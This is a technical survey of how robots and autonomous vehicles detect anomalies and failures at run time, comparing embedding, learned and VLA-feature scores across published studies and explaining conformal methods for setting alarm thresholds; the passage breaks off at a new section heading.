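In 2024 Sinha and colleagues tested embedding scores on text descriptions of scenes before trying images. They created three sets of scenarios: 1,551 for a warehouse robot sorting objects on a conveyor belt, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi. Each scenario lists a few objects and how they relate. Some anomalies are obvious, such as a leaking bleach bottle on the conveyor belt. Those for the air taxi are subtler, so a flying bird is nominal but a large swarming flock is an anomaly.

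The researchers compared embeddings from nine language models. Six had between 110 million and about 7 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI models of undisclosed size. The score was an embedding's mean similarity to the five closest entries in the cache of nominal embeddings, and the threshold was the 95th percentile of nominal scores.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many of the nominal concepts the cache covered. It rose quickly and then levelled off when the researchers added randomly chosen scenarios, but kept rising steadily when they added new concepts. With a sparse cache, even an ordinary new scene has no close match, so the flock of birds doesn't stand out. Once the cache also holds blimps and quadcopters, ordinary scenes score low and the flock is easier to separate from them. A few flights somewhere different would therefore probably help more than a thousand more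 over the same fields in the same weather.

The choice of score formula mattered little for most models once coverage was good. Changing the threshold had a larger effect. In the air taxi scenarios, raising the threshold from the 75th to the 95th percentile of nominal scores increased the accuracy of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 83% to 94%.

The language model's size was also a poor predictor of performance. MPNet, with 110 million parameters, reached 93% on the same test, while one of OpenAI's embedding models reached 85%. MPNet's developers had trained it specifically to produce embeddings, and the researchers concluded that the kind of training mattered more than size.

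They also asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, to label each scene as nominal or anomalous. It was right 75% of the time when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned step by step. This comparison is weak evidence about current models. It was also uneven in 2024, because the embedding scores could draw on a large record of what was normal for the robot, which GPT-4 did not have.

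### When a new road looks like an anomaly

Written descriptions of scenes don't test perception, so Sinha and colleagues ran a more realistic test with images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In nominal scenes, the car approached a stop sign or a traffic light. In anomalous scenes, it approached a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. Real self-driving cars have made mistakes in both of these anomalous situations.

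The researchers computed one score from text and another directly from the camera image. For the text score, they used Mistral to embed a list of the objects in view. For the image score, they used CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same embedding space. At first the cache included nominal images from every route in the test. The researchers then removed all images of routes on which any anomaly appeared, so the car was effectively driving those routes for the first time.

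| Score | Cache | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from images | All routes | 86% | 5% | 90% |
| CLIP, from images | Only routes without anomalies | 99% | 57% | 71% |
| Mistral, from text | All routes | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Mistral, from text | Only routes without anomalies | 96% | 19% | 89% |

CLIP's detection rate rose to 99%, but only because the monitor was now flagging most images of any kind.

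This happens because a CLIP embedding mixes the meaning of a scene with its appearance, and the cosine similarity combines both in a single number. In the first test, the cache held pictures of the same stretch of road without the billboard, so the closest match had the same buildings, trees and road layout and differed mainly in lacking the billboard. On a new road, everything in the background differs as well, so the similarity drops even though nothing has changed that should affect how the car drives.

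The method's way of setting the threshold probably made things worse. It scores each stored image against the rest of the cache, which includes other images from the same drive. Those matches are unusually close, so the threshold is too strict for a road the car has never visited.

Sinha and colleagues' results don't fully support their description of the text approach as unaffected by visual novelty. A list of objects leaves out the look of the buildings, but Mistral's false-alarm rate still rose from 5% to 19%, and the balanced accuracy of the smaller MPNet fell from 82% to 72%. A new route may bring new combinations of objects as well as new scenery.

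The text scores in the table also benefited from lists of objects that the researchers had corrected by hand. Mistral's mean accuracy was 94% with the corrected lists but 70% with the raw output of the object detector, which sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as "an image of a stop sign". They argue that a well-engineered car would have a more reliable detector. Even so, the test shows that the accuracy of a text score depends partly on the component that describes the images.

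The 5% figure is more relevant to a delivery van that repeats the same route every day, while the 57% figure is more relevant to a vehicle that regularly visits new streets.

### Learned and untrained scores in FAIL-Detect

The CARLA tests scored single images. In 2025 Xu and colleagues compared scores over whole runs of robot arms, using policies learned from human demonstrations. Their method, FAIL-Detect, first computes a score at each time step, then compares it with a threshold that can change over the run. These two stages are separate, so the researchers could swap in different scores.

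Xu and colleagues tested nine anomaly scores, which they divide into learned and post-hoc. The six learned scores, including logpZO and random network distillation, come from networks trained on successful demonstrations. The other three need no training of their own: STAC, PCA-kmeans and a measure of how smooth the planned movement is.

The four simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame with a hanging tool, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run, as if someone had bumped it. They tested flow-matching policies in 1,000 runs per task under ordinary conditions and 2,000 with the camera bump. They tested diffusion policies, which take longer to generate actions, in 125 and 250 runs per task respectively.

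In tests on real hardware, two robot arms folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill. The changes in these tests included a person tugging the towel during the run, a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and a green cleaning towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Each hardware setting had 20 or 50 test runs.

With the best anomaly score chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. A team that had to choose one score beforehand would do somewhat worse. Even at 76% balanced accuracy, a detector that flagged 5% of successful runs would miss 43% of failures.

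The learned scores did better overall. Xu and colleagues counted how often each score ranked in the top three across 16 simulated comparisons (eight settings, each with two accuracy measures). For flow-matching policies, logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times, random network distillation 10, STAC nine and PCA-kmeans three. logpZO's lead was larger in first places, with nine or ten (the paper gives both figures) against four for STAC, two for random network distillation and none for PCA-kmeans. The count favours sensitive detectors because half the comparisons use the version of weighted accuracy that gives most weight to rare failures.

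Some of the apparent gap between STAC and the learned scores came from their thresholds. In the main comparison, STAC used a constant threshold, as its designers had proposed, while the other scores used thresholds that varied over the run. STAC is a running total, so a constant threshold tends to produce late alarms. On the peg task, its average detection time was 352 steps, while successful runs lasted 151 on average. With a varying threshold, detection time fell to 119 steps and weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. The change made detection faster in all eight settings but lowered weighted accuracy in three.

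The difference in speed is harder to dispute. STAC takes about 40 times as long to compute as logpZO, so it was left out of the hardware tests, which compare learned scores with only the other two post-hoc ones. Across 12 hardware comparisons, logpZO came first seven times and in the top three nine times. But PCA-kmeans, which did badly in simulation, reached the top three seven times, only one fewer than random network distillation.

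The hardware rankings could easily change because the samples are small. When the arms folded the towel in ordinary conditions, only two of the 20 test runs failed. A detector could catch only 0%, 50% or 100% of the failures, so each failure it caught raised its balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score can detect a dropped nut but may miss a hazard that is visible only in the images.

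### The same score with a different policy

In 2026 Seligmann and colleagues checked whether these rankings carry over to larger policies by testing six scores or combinations of scores on two VLA models, X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion). They used six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy, and LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies familiar tasks to test how well a policy generalises.

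Their main measure of accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate. A perfect anomaly score has an area of 1, while a random one has an area roughly equal to the share of runs that failed. An area of 0.6 may therefore be good on a task with few failures and poor on a task with many. The measure is more useful for ranking detectors on the same runs than for comparing tasks.

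STAC's ranking among the detectors varied with the policy and the task. On LIBERO-Plus, its average area was the best of all the detectors with X-VLA, at 1.00 after rounding, and the worst with π0.5, at 0.45. On the real tasks with X-VLA, its area ranged from 0.98 for a task with cups to 0.18 for one with a drawer. Every other detector reached at least 0.83 on the drawer task.

High accuracy didn't always mean early alarms either. With X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, the VLA-FAIL combination of action-chunk consistency and Mahalanobis distance had a slightly lower precision-recall area than STAC, 0.94. But its area for penalised detection time was 0.18, against 0.31 for STAC (lower is better). STAC might suit a robot that can stop and try again, but one holding a pan of hot oil would need the earlier alarm.

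Action-chunk consistency alone did at least as well as STAC on most of the real tasks. The combined detector's performance varied less across tasks than that of either of its parts, but a weak part could lower its score. With π0.5 on the kitchen task, action-chunk consistency alone reached 0.99, the Mahalanobis score 0.62 and the combination 0.74. The Mahalanobis result was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82 over three random seeds. The seed determines which noise sample the monitor uses to compute its features, so one unlucky draw may make the score unreliable.

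Seligmann and colleagues also tested two learned scores, random network distillation and logpZO, on the same internal VLA features that their Mahalanobis score uses. Neither did better than the Mahalanobis distance on average in the test that combines precision with detection time, and both needed extra training. A simple distance may be enough once a large policy has produced informative features. FAIL-Detect's learned scores used different features, from image encoders trained alongside much smaller policies, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

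### Does training on failures help with new tasks?

All the scores described so far use only nominal data. If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a classifier to recognise them. The usual objection is that the classifier will learn the failures of the tasks it has seen and miss the failures of new tasks.

SAFE, a detector from 2025, learns from the internal features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which may change in similar ways when different tasks go wrong. It needs only one success-or-failure label per run, but it applies that label to every time step, so it mislabels correct actions in failed runs. For example, if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the grasp as a failure too.

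Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, propose a way round this. Their detector is a small recurrent network that reads the VLA model's features step by step and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. It too learns from one label per run, but training compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

loss between runs = max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

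With a margin m of 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.8 and a successful run that peaks at 0.3 give a loss of 0.5. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap between the two peaks. The loss uses only each run's peak, so the score doesn't have to be high during the good grasp.

A second loss trains the scores for the rest of the failed run. It treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score from that step on above the average before it. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the failure starts at the third step, and the averages are 0.1 before and 0.8 after. This loss is then zero, because the gap of 0.7 is larger than the margin of 0.5 that the researchers used for one policy.

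Park and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector by giving every step its run's label. Balanced accuracy was 19.4 percentage points lower than with the changed labels for one VLA model, OpenVLA, and 18.6 points lower for another, π0.

The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks kept out of training to test generalisation. SAFE-MLP is the better of two versions of SAFE, and k-NN is a cosine similarity score based on the nearest stored embeddings. The first three rows are from simulations and the last two are from a real robot arm.

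| Policy and benchmark | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | k-NN | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.9% | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89.2% | 80.1% | 62.3% | 68.1% | 49.0% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71.3% | 64.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| π0.5, cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% | 65.8% | 66.0% | not tested |
| π0.5, kitchen | 97.2% | 87.8% | 64.4% | 83.7% | not tested |

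Hide-and-Seek ranked first in every test, usually by a wide margin. On VLABench, however, it led k-NN by less than one percentage point, well within the variation between random seeds, and SAFE-MLP did worse there than both k-NN and logpZO. The recurrent-network version of SAFE did worse than logpZO in three of the five tests. Labelled failures helped only when the method had a suitable way of learning from them.

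The comparison with nominal-only detectors is less direct than it looks in the table. Park and colleagues gave k-NN, logpZO and the other distance and density scores examples of failures too, so that all the methods had similar information. This makes the comparison of methods fairer, but a robot without failure data could not use these versions. STAC used no failure data, but it had only 10 sampled action chunks per step, whereas Xu and colleagues used 256.

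The tests suit a failure-trained detector in two other ways. First, the policies succeeded only 40% to 84% of the time, so they produced many failures to train on. A mature robot that fails once in a thousand runs would take far longer to produce as many. Second, the unseen tasks came from the same benchmark and policy as the training tasks, so many of the failures may have been of familiar kinds, such as a poor grasp. The tests don't show how the detector would respond to a failure unlike any in its training data, and detecting such failures is the main reason for using nominal data.

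The false-alarm targets were also loose. The figures are averages over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, while Xu and colleagues used 5%. A ranking at one false-alarm rate may not hold at another, as the example with scores A and B showed.

Park and colleagues also compared their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with an open 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that judged each frame of the video. The model's balanced accuracy was 71%, against 84% for Hide-and-Seek, and it took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second. The test counted a run as failed if the model flagged even one frame, which makes false alarms likely. A larger model with a less strict rule might do better, but it would probably be even slower.

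### Rankings that recur

The results from Park and colleagues can also be used to check the earlier rankings. They include 10 comparisons, covering seen and unseen tasks in five settings. In balanced accuracy, logpZO beat random network distillation and PCA-kmeans in nine comparisons each. Xu and colleagues found the same order in simulation with different policies, so the ranking is probably not specific to one test.

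logpZO had a much smaller advantage over simple distances. It beat the k-NN score in seven of the 10 comparisons and the Mahalanobis distance in six, often by a small margin. This agrees with Seligmann and colleagues' results on VLA features. A team that already has a good embedding could reasonably start with a distance, and train a density model only if the distance doesn't detect anomalies well enough.

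Scores that depend on the policy's planned actions vary most in performance from one policy to another. STAC, for example, came first or last depending on which VLA model it monitored, so a result from one policy is weak evidence about another. Scores based on unusual inputs tend to rise in new surroundings even when nothing is wrong. On OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% on seen tasks to 51% on unseen ones, which is about chance.

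All these rankings leave out some promising scores. Xu, Seligmann, Park and their respective colleagues did not test a world model like the one Ward and colleagues built, or the object paths that Rolland and colleagues track. We won't know how these rank until someone tests them on the same policies and tasks as the other scores.

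## How is a threshold set from nominal data?

Because recorded failures are scarce, engineers usually compute the threshold τ from nominal data. They decide what share α of nominal observations may set off an alarm, then find the τ that gives this rate.

### Quantiles of nominal scores

The simplest method is to score N nominal observations and set τ to the smallest value with at least (1 − α)N of the scores at or below it. With 200 observations and α = 0.05, τ is the 190th score in ascending order, and the ten higher scores would have set off alarms. This τ is an empirical quantile, as is the threshold that Sinha and colleagues use in AESOP.

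When a monitor compares new observations with a store of old ones, engineers shouldn't set the threshold by scoring each stored embedding against the whole store, because its closest match is itself, with a cosine similarity of 1. Every stored observation would then score −1, τ would also be −1, and any new observation that isn't an exact match would set off an alarm.

Averaging over the five closest entries makes the mistake harder to notice but doesn't remove it. Suppose an embedding's closest other entries all have a similarity of 0.90, so the correct score is −0.90. If the embedding counts as one of its own five neighbours, the mean similarity is (1 + 4 × 0.90)/5 = 0.92 and the score is −0.92. The threshold is then too low, so the robot raises more false alarms than its engineers intended.

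This is why AESOP scores each stored observation only against the others, a method called leave-one-out. For 10,000 observations, this takes about 50 million comparisons, all before deployment. Leave-one-out still compares each observation with near-copies from the same drive, which was likely the problem in the CARLA tests. Leaving out the observation's whole drive would better imitate a first visit to a road.

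Leave-one-out is impractical for most trained scores. A random network distillation predictor, for example, learns to make small errors on its training data, so its scores there are lower than on new nominal data. To leave out one observation at a time, engineers would have to train the predictor N times. They can use less computation by keeping some nominal data out of training, as a calibration set, and computing the quantile from its scores.

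### How much the choice of quantile matters

Sinha and colleagues tested several quantiles on their written air taxi scenarios. The table gives the accuracy of the five-neighbour score with three embedding models, averaged over five random samples of the nominal data.

| Embedding model | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ada 002 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| MPNet | 83% | 91% | 93% |
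| Mistral | 83% | 91% | 94% |

The results varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between samples. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the detector is reasonably robust to the choice of threshold, though better calibration could improve it. The choice still changed how the methods compared. GPT-4, at 86% with step-by-step reasoning, did better than all three embedding models when their thresholds were set at the 75th percentile, but worse than MPNet and Mistral at the 95th.

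These results don't show that the 95th percentile is the right choice for a real air taxi. Plain accuracy is misleading when anomalies are rare, and test sets usually contain far more of them than a robot would encounter in service. The next table shows the effect with invented error rates.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy if half of cases are anomalies | Accuracy if 1 in 1,000 is |
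|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 25% | 5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 10% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 60% | 70.0% | 99.8% |

When half of the cases are anomalies, the 95th percentile gives the highest accuracy. When anomalies are rare, the 99.9th percentile does, even though it misses most of them. A threshold chosen for accuracy on a balanced test set may therefore give far too many false alarms in service, and one chosen for accuracy in service may miss too many anomalies to be useful for safety. Engineers have to choose α based on how many false alarms operators can tolerate and how much harm a missed anomaly would do.

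### The conformal threshold

An empirical quantile limits the share of calibration scores above τ. It doesn't quite limit the share of new scores above τ, because engineers chose τ to fit the calibration scores. Conformal prediction corrects for this with a small change of rank. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a monitor, it works as follows:

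1. Engineers divide the nominal data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples. They build the score using only the training set.
2. They score the n calibration examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and set τ to the k-th score.

The reasoning assumes only that the calibration scores and a new nominal score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Scores drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a change of camera or season can violate the assumption.

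Imagine putting the new score in a line with the n calibration scores, sorted from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places. It exceeds τ only if at least k calibration scores are below it, which puts it in one of the places from k + 1 to n + 1. There are n + 1 − k such places, so:

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

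The last step holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only make a false alarm less likely. The argument uses the order of the scores but not their distribution, so it holds whether the score is a cosine similarity, a reconstruction error or a log-likelihood.

With n = 50 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. The threshold is therefore the 49th smallest of the 50 scores, and a new nominal score exceeds it with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. Without the correction, the threshold would be the 48th smallest score, because 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 rounds up to 48. A new nominal score exceeds that with probability 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% target.

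With too few examples, the required rank doesn't exist. For n = 18, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The only threshold that satisfies the bound is then infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm. In general, k is at most n only if:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A target of α = 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration examples, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. A target of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999.

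Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same comparison as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(n + 1)

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the threshold. If three of 50 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 4/51 ≈ 0.078, so a monitor with α = 0.05 raises no alarm. A p-value is easier to interpret than a raw score, and p-values can be compared even when the raw scores can't, as with a squared norm of 310 and a cosine score of −0.81.

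When the data is split, examples in the calibration set can't also serve as stored neighbours or training data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) proves that a score based on the distance to the nearest stored example doesn't need the split. Engineers can compute the leave-one-out scores and take the k-th as the threshold, using the same corrected rank.

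This works because adding the new example to the store before rescoring the old ones could only give them a closer neighbour and so lower their scores. Leaving it out can therefore only raise the threshold, which never adds false alarms. Feldman and colleagues apply their theorem to unsafe states, but it holds for independent draws from any distribution. With the corrected rank, it should therefore also cover AESOP's simplest score, as long as the stored observations are independent, unlike successive frames from one flight.

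### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 3.9% above is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A team collects one set, computes one threshold and uses it for every later decision. If that set happens to lack odd but harmless scenes, τ will be too low, and the false-alarm rate will stay too high until someone recalibrates the monitor.

When the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the size of this effect has an exact formula. As *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) explains for a robot's outlier detector, the share of nominal data at or below the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The realised false-alarm rate is the remaining share, so it has:

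mean = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)

standard deviation = √( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) )

For n = 50 and k = 49, the realised rate has a mean of 3.9%, a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and a 28% chance of exceeding the 5% target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution and notes that the spread grows as the calibration set shrinks. The table shows this growth for α = 0.05.

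| Calibration examples | Rank of τ | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 50 | 49 | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 3% |
| 200 | 191 | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | almost zero |

Nineteen examples are enough for the bound to apply, but with only nineteen there is a one-in-seven chance that the false-alarm rate will be more than twice the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500 examples in their introductory case. The examples should be independent, so 500 frames from one flight would not be enough.

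Bates and colleagues argue that a false-alarm bound that holds only on average over possible calibration sets may not satisfy a team that has just one. They construct p-values with a stronger guarantee, that the team has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of drawing a calibration set for which the bound holds.

Suppose a single threshold τ is set to the highest of n calibration scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all n scores came from the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. At n = 59 this is just under 5%, so a team with 59 independent examples can use the highest score and be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. But the average false-alarm rate is then only 1/60, or 1.7%, so the threshold is higher than a 5% average would require and misses more anomalies. Bates and colleagues also found in their experiments that stronger guarantees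 sometimes made outliers harder to detect.

### A false-alarm bound does not limit misses

Even with conformal prediction, nominal data alone can't be used to estimate the miss rate. In an extreme case, a monitor could ignore the robot's sensors and draw its score at random. The random scores are exchangeable, so a conformal threshold with α = 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. But the monitor would miss at least about 95% of anomalies on average. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, for conformal prediction in general, the guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on how good the score is.

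This limitation also affects monitors that control the robot directly. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a robot arm that uses a world model to predict the results of its actions, for example while pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. Such a model can make badly wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. In a simple driving example, a model trained without data on cars entering a forbidden area predicted that a car would jump from the area to a safe place.

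The researchers therefore measure how much an ensemble of predictors disagrees about each imagined step, and the robot avoids any step where the disagreement is above a threshold. A threshold that is too low makes the robot avoid ordinary movements, while one that is too high may let it act on a wrong prediction and knock down the tower.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out data of the same kind as the model's training data, because labelled examples of unfamiliar situations are by definition unavailable. The guarantee limits how often the robot wrongly rejects a familiar step, but it doesn't cover whether the robot rejects dangerous unfamiliar ones. That depends on how much the ensemble's members disagree about those steps, which only testing can determine.

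### Bounding the miss rate with unsafe examples

If engineers have recordings of unsafe situations, they can apply the rank argument to those instead. Suppose they have m unsafe examples and set τ just below the lowest of their scores. A new unsafe example goes undetected only if its score is lower than all m others. If it is exchangeable with them, the probability of this is 1/(m + 1). More generally, a threshold just below the j-th lowest unsafe score gives:

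P(miss) = j/(m + 1)

For a target miss rate of 5%, the team needs at least 19 unsafe examples. With 30, it would use the lowest score as the threshold, and the miss rate would average 1/31, or 3.2%.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this method for warning systems and tested it on recordings of real driving. The warning system used an existing model's forecasts of other road users' movements to estimate how close one would come, and gave a warning if the distance was too small compared with the unsafe examples. The researchers used one trajectory per scene because trajectories from the same scene are related.

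With about 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate averaged over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the theoretical limit. The false alarm rate was well below 1% on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

The team also tested a neural network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When they replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. The random monitor above did the opposite, keeping false alarms low but missing nearly everything.

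Too few unsafe examples have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that, with m unsafe examples and a target miss rate of ε, no rule based only on the order of the scores can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 − (m + 1)ε. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, no such rule can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 50%.

They present the small number of examples as the method's main advantage. They calculate that a standard statistical guarantee needs at least log(1/δ)/(2ε²) unsafe examples, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For ε and δ of 5%, that is about 600. This comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the inequality behind the formula is loose when misses are rare. If a threshold fixed beforehand catches all of 59 independent unsafe examples, a team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. The conformal method needs fewer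 examples partly because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over calibration sets.

Luo and colleagues accept that an average may suit a driver better than a company. A driver will probably face very few potential collisions, but a company with a large fleet could have many failures at once if they are correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that large swings are unlikely in practice, because the variance of the miss rate between random splits was small. On a second driving data set, it was 0.0014 for ε = 0.06. But that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the 6% target. Some of the spread must come from the limited number of unsafe examples in each test.

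### What unsafe examples cost

How hard it is to collect unsafe examples depends on what counts as unsafe. In the driving tests, a situation was unsafe if another road user came within a chosen distance, so a computer could label ordinary recordings and no crashes were needed. The bound then limits the share of close approaches that the system misses, but not the share of crashes, because crashes may be an unusual subset of close approaches.

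Feldman and colleagues instead used human judgement to identify unsafe flights in a realistic simulator. A neural network flew a quadrotor towards a gate, and one of the researchers watched recordings of 200 flights, stopping a recording when the quadrotor seemed unlikely to pass through. The team stored the image at the stopping point of each of the 45 flights judged unsafe. The warning system measures how close a new image is to these stored images and raises an alarm when it is close enough.

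In each of 20 random splits, the team built the system from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights and tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below its target with all four ways of turning images into embeddings, though some gave more false alarms than others.

The guarantee covers whole flights as well as single images. If the system would raise an alarm at the final unsafe image, it will raise at least one during that flight, because checking earlier images can only add alarms. But an alarm at the last moment also satisfies the guarantee, and it may come too late to help. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest stopping recordings early, or storing an image from several steps before the failure.

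They also show how to choose the target miss rate from the share of runs β that become unsafe:

P(run becomes unsafe without a warning) ≤ εβ

In the gate test, β was 45/200, or 22.5%. To keep unwarned failures to 1% of flights, a team would need ε = 0.01/0.225 = 4.4%, which requires at least 22 unsafe examples. With a more reliable robot, the team can accept a higher ε, but failures take longer to collect. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 30 unsafe examples will take about 30,000 runs. Simulation makes these runs easier to collect, but the bound holds for the real robot only if its failures resemble the simulated ones. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of failure that no one has recorded.

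Recordings of unsafe situations can improve the score as well as the threshold. Feldman and colleagues compared three scores in simulated flights around obstacles, setting all the thresholds from unsafe examples. The best score used the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe state. A score based only on the distance to safe states met the same miss-rate bound but gave many false alarms, because new flights often started far from the recorded ones.

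A team with both nominal and unsafe examples can check whether one threshold satisfies both bounds. Suppose 50 nominal examples require τ to be at least 0.62 for a 5% false-alarm target, and the lowest score among 30 unsafe examples is 0.70. Any threshold from 0.62 up to just below 0.70 meets both 5% targets. If the lowest unsafe score were 0.50, no threshold would meet both. More data would make the two limits more precise, but if the underlying distributions of nominal and unsafe scores overlap, the team must find a better score or accept more errors of one kind.

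## How is a threshold set for a whole run?

A conformal threshold limits the chance that one new nominal observation sets off an alarm. But a robot's monitor checks many observations in each run, and a single alarm may stop the robot. Engineers therefore need a threshold that limits the share of successful runs with any alarm.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in a normal run is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so about 99.4% of normal runs will have at least one.

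Real steps are rarely independent. Camera frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the score never changed during a run, all 100 steps would give the same result, and only 5% of normal runs would have a false alarm. If it changed once every ten steps, each run would have ten independent chances of a false alarm, and about 40% of normal runs would have at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In both cases, the average is five flagged steps per run, the same as with independent steps, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

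One way to allow for unknown correlation is to divide α by the number of steps. With a target of 0.05% at each of 100 steps, at most 5% of normal runs have a false alarm, however the steps are correlated. But a conformal threshold at 0.05% needs at least 1,999 calibration examples. Frames from the same run aren't independent, so the threshold could require 1,999 separate runs.

Römer and colleagues tested a threshold that they computed separately at each time step, without limiting the total false-alarm rate over a run. When either of FIPER's two scores could trigger an alarm on its own, the monitor flagged 95% of successful runs, although the targets were between 1% and 10%. This was partly because the chance of a false alarm compounds over time steps, and partly because many test runs had altered objects or positions, which the calibration runs did not.

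### Calibrating on the highest score in each run

A simpler solution is to treat the whole run as one calibration example:

1. Engineers record n successful runs.
2. For each run, they keep only the highest score at any step.
3. They set τ to the k-th lowest of these n maxima, where k is the conformal rank for n examples.

A new run sets off an alarm at some step only if its highest score exceeds τ. The usual rank argument then applies to the maxima, as Römer and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2:

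P(a new successful run has any alarm) ≤ α

The proof assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. It makes no assumption about the steps within a run, so they can be correlated in any way.

Setting a threshold for whole runs leaves far fewer calibration examples, because each run counts as one. Fifty runs of 100 steps provide 50 examples, not 5,000. On their two real-robot tasks, Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs, and the lowest target false-alarm rate that ten examples can support is 1/11, or 9.1%. They averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, so on those tasks the guarantee could apply only at 10%. They also trained the network behind one of FIPER's two scores on the calibration runs. They acknowledge that the proof needs separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well. That score's threshold is probably still too low,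 because the network gives low scores to its training data.

Römer and colleagues call the constant threshold conservative. It is conservative in that it has to be higher than the normal peaks anywhere in the run. If the score usually peaks at 5 during a grasp, a rise from 1 to 4 while the arm is moving through empty space doesn't set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is still not far below its target. With 50 runs and α = 0.05, it averages 3.9%, the same as for single observations.

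The run-level bound also affects how engineers combine two scores. Under an "and" rule, both thresholds can use the full α. Under an "or" rule, a team that wants to guarantee an overall bound of 5% could give each score a target of 2.5%, which requires at least 39 runs instead of 19.

### A threshold that follows the task

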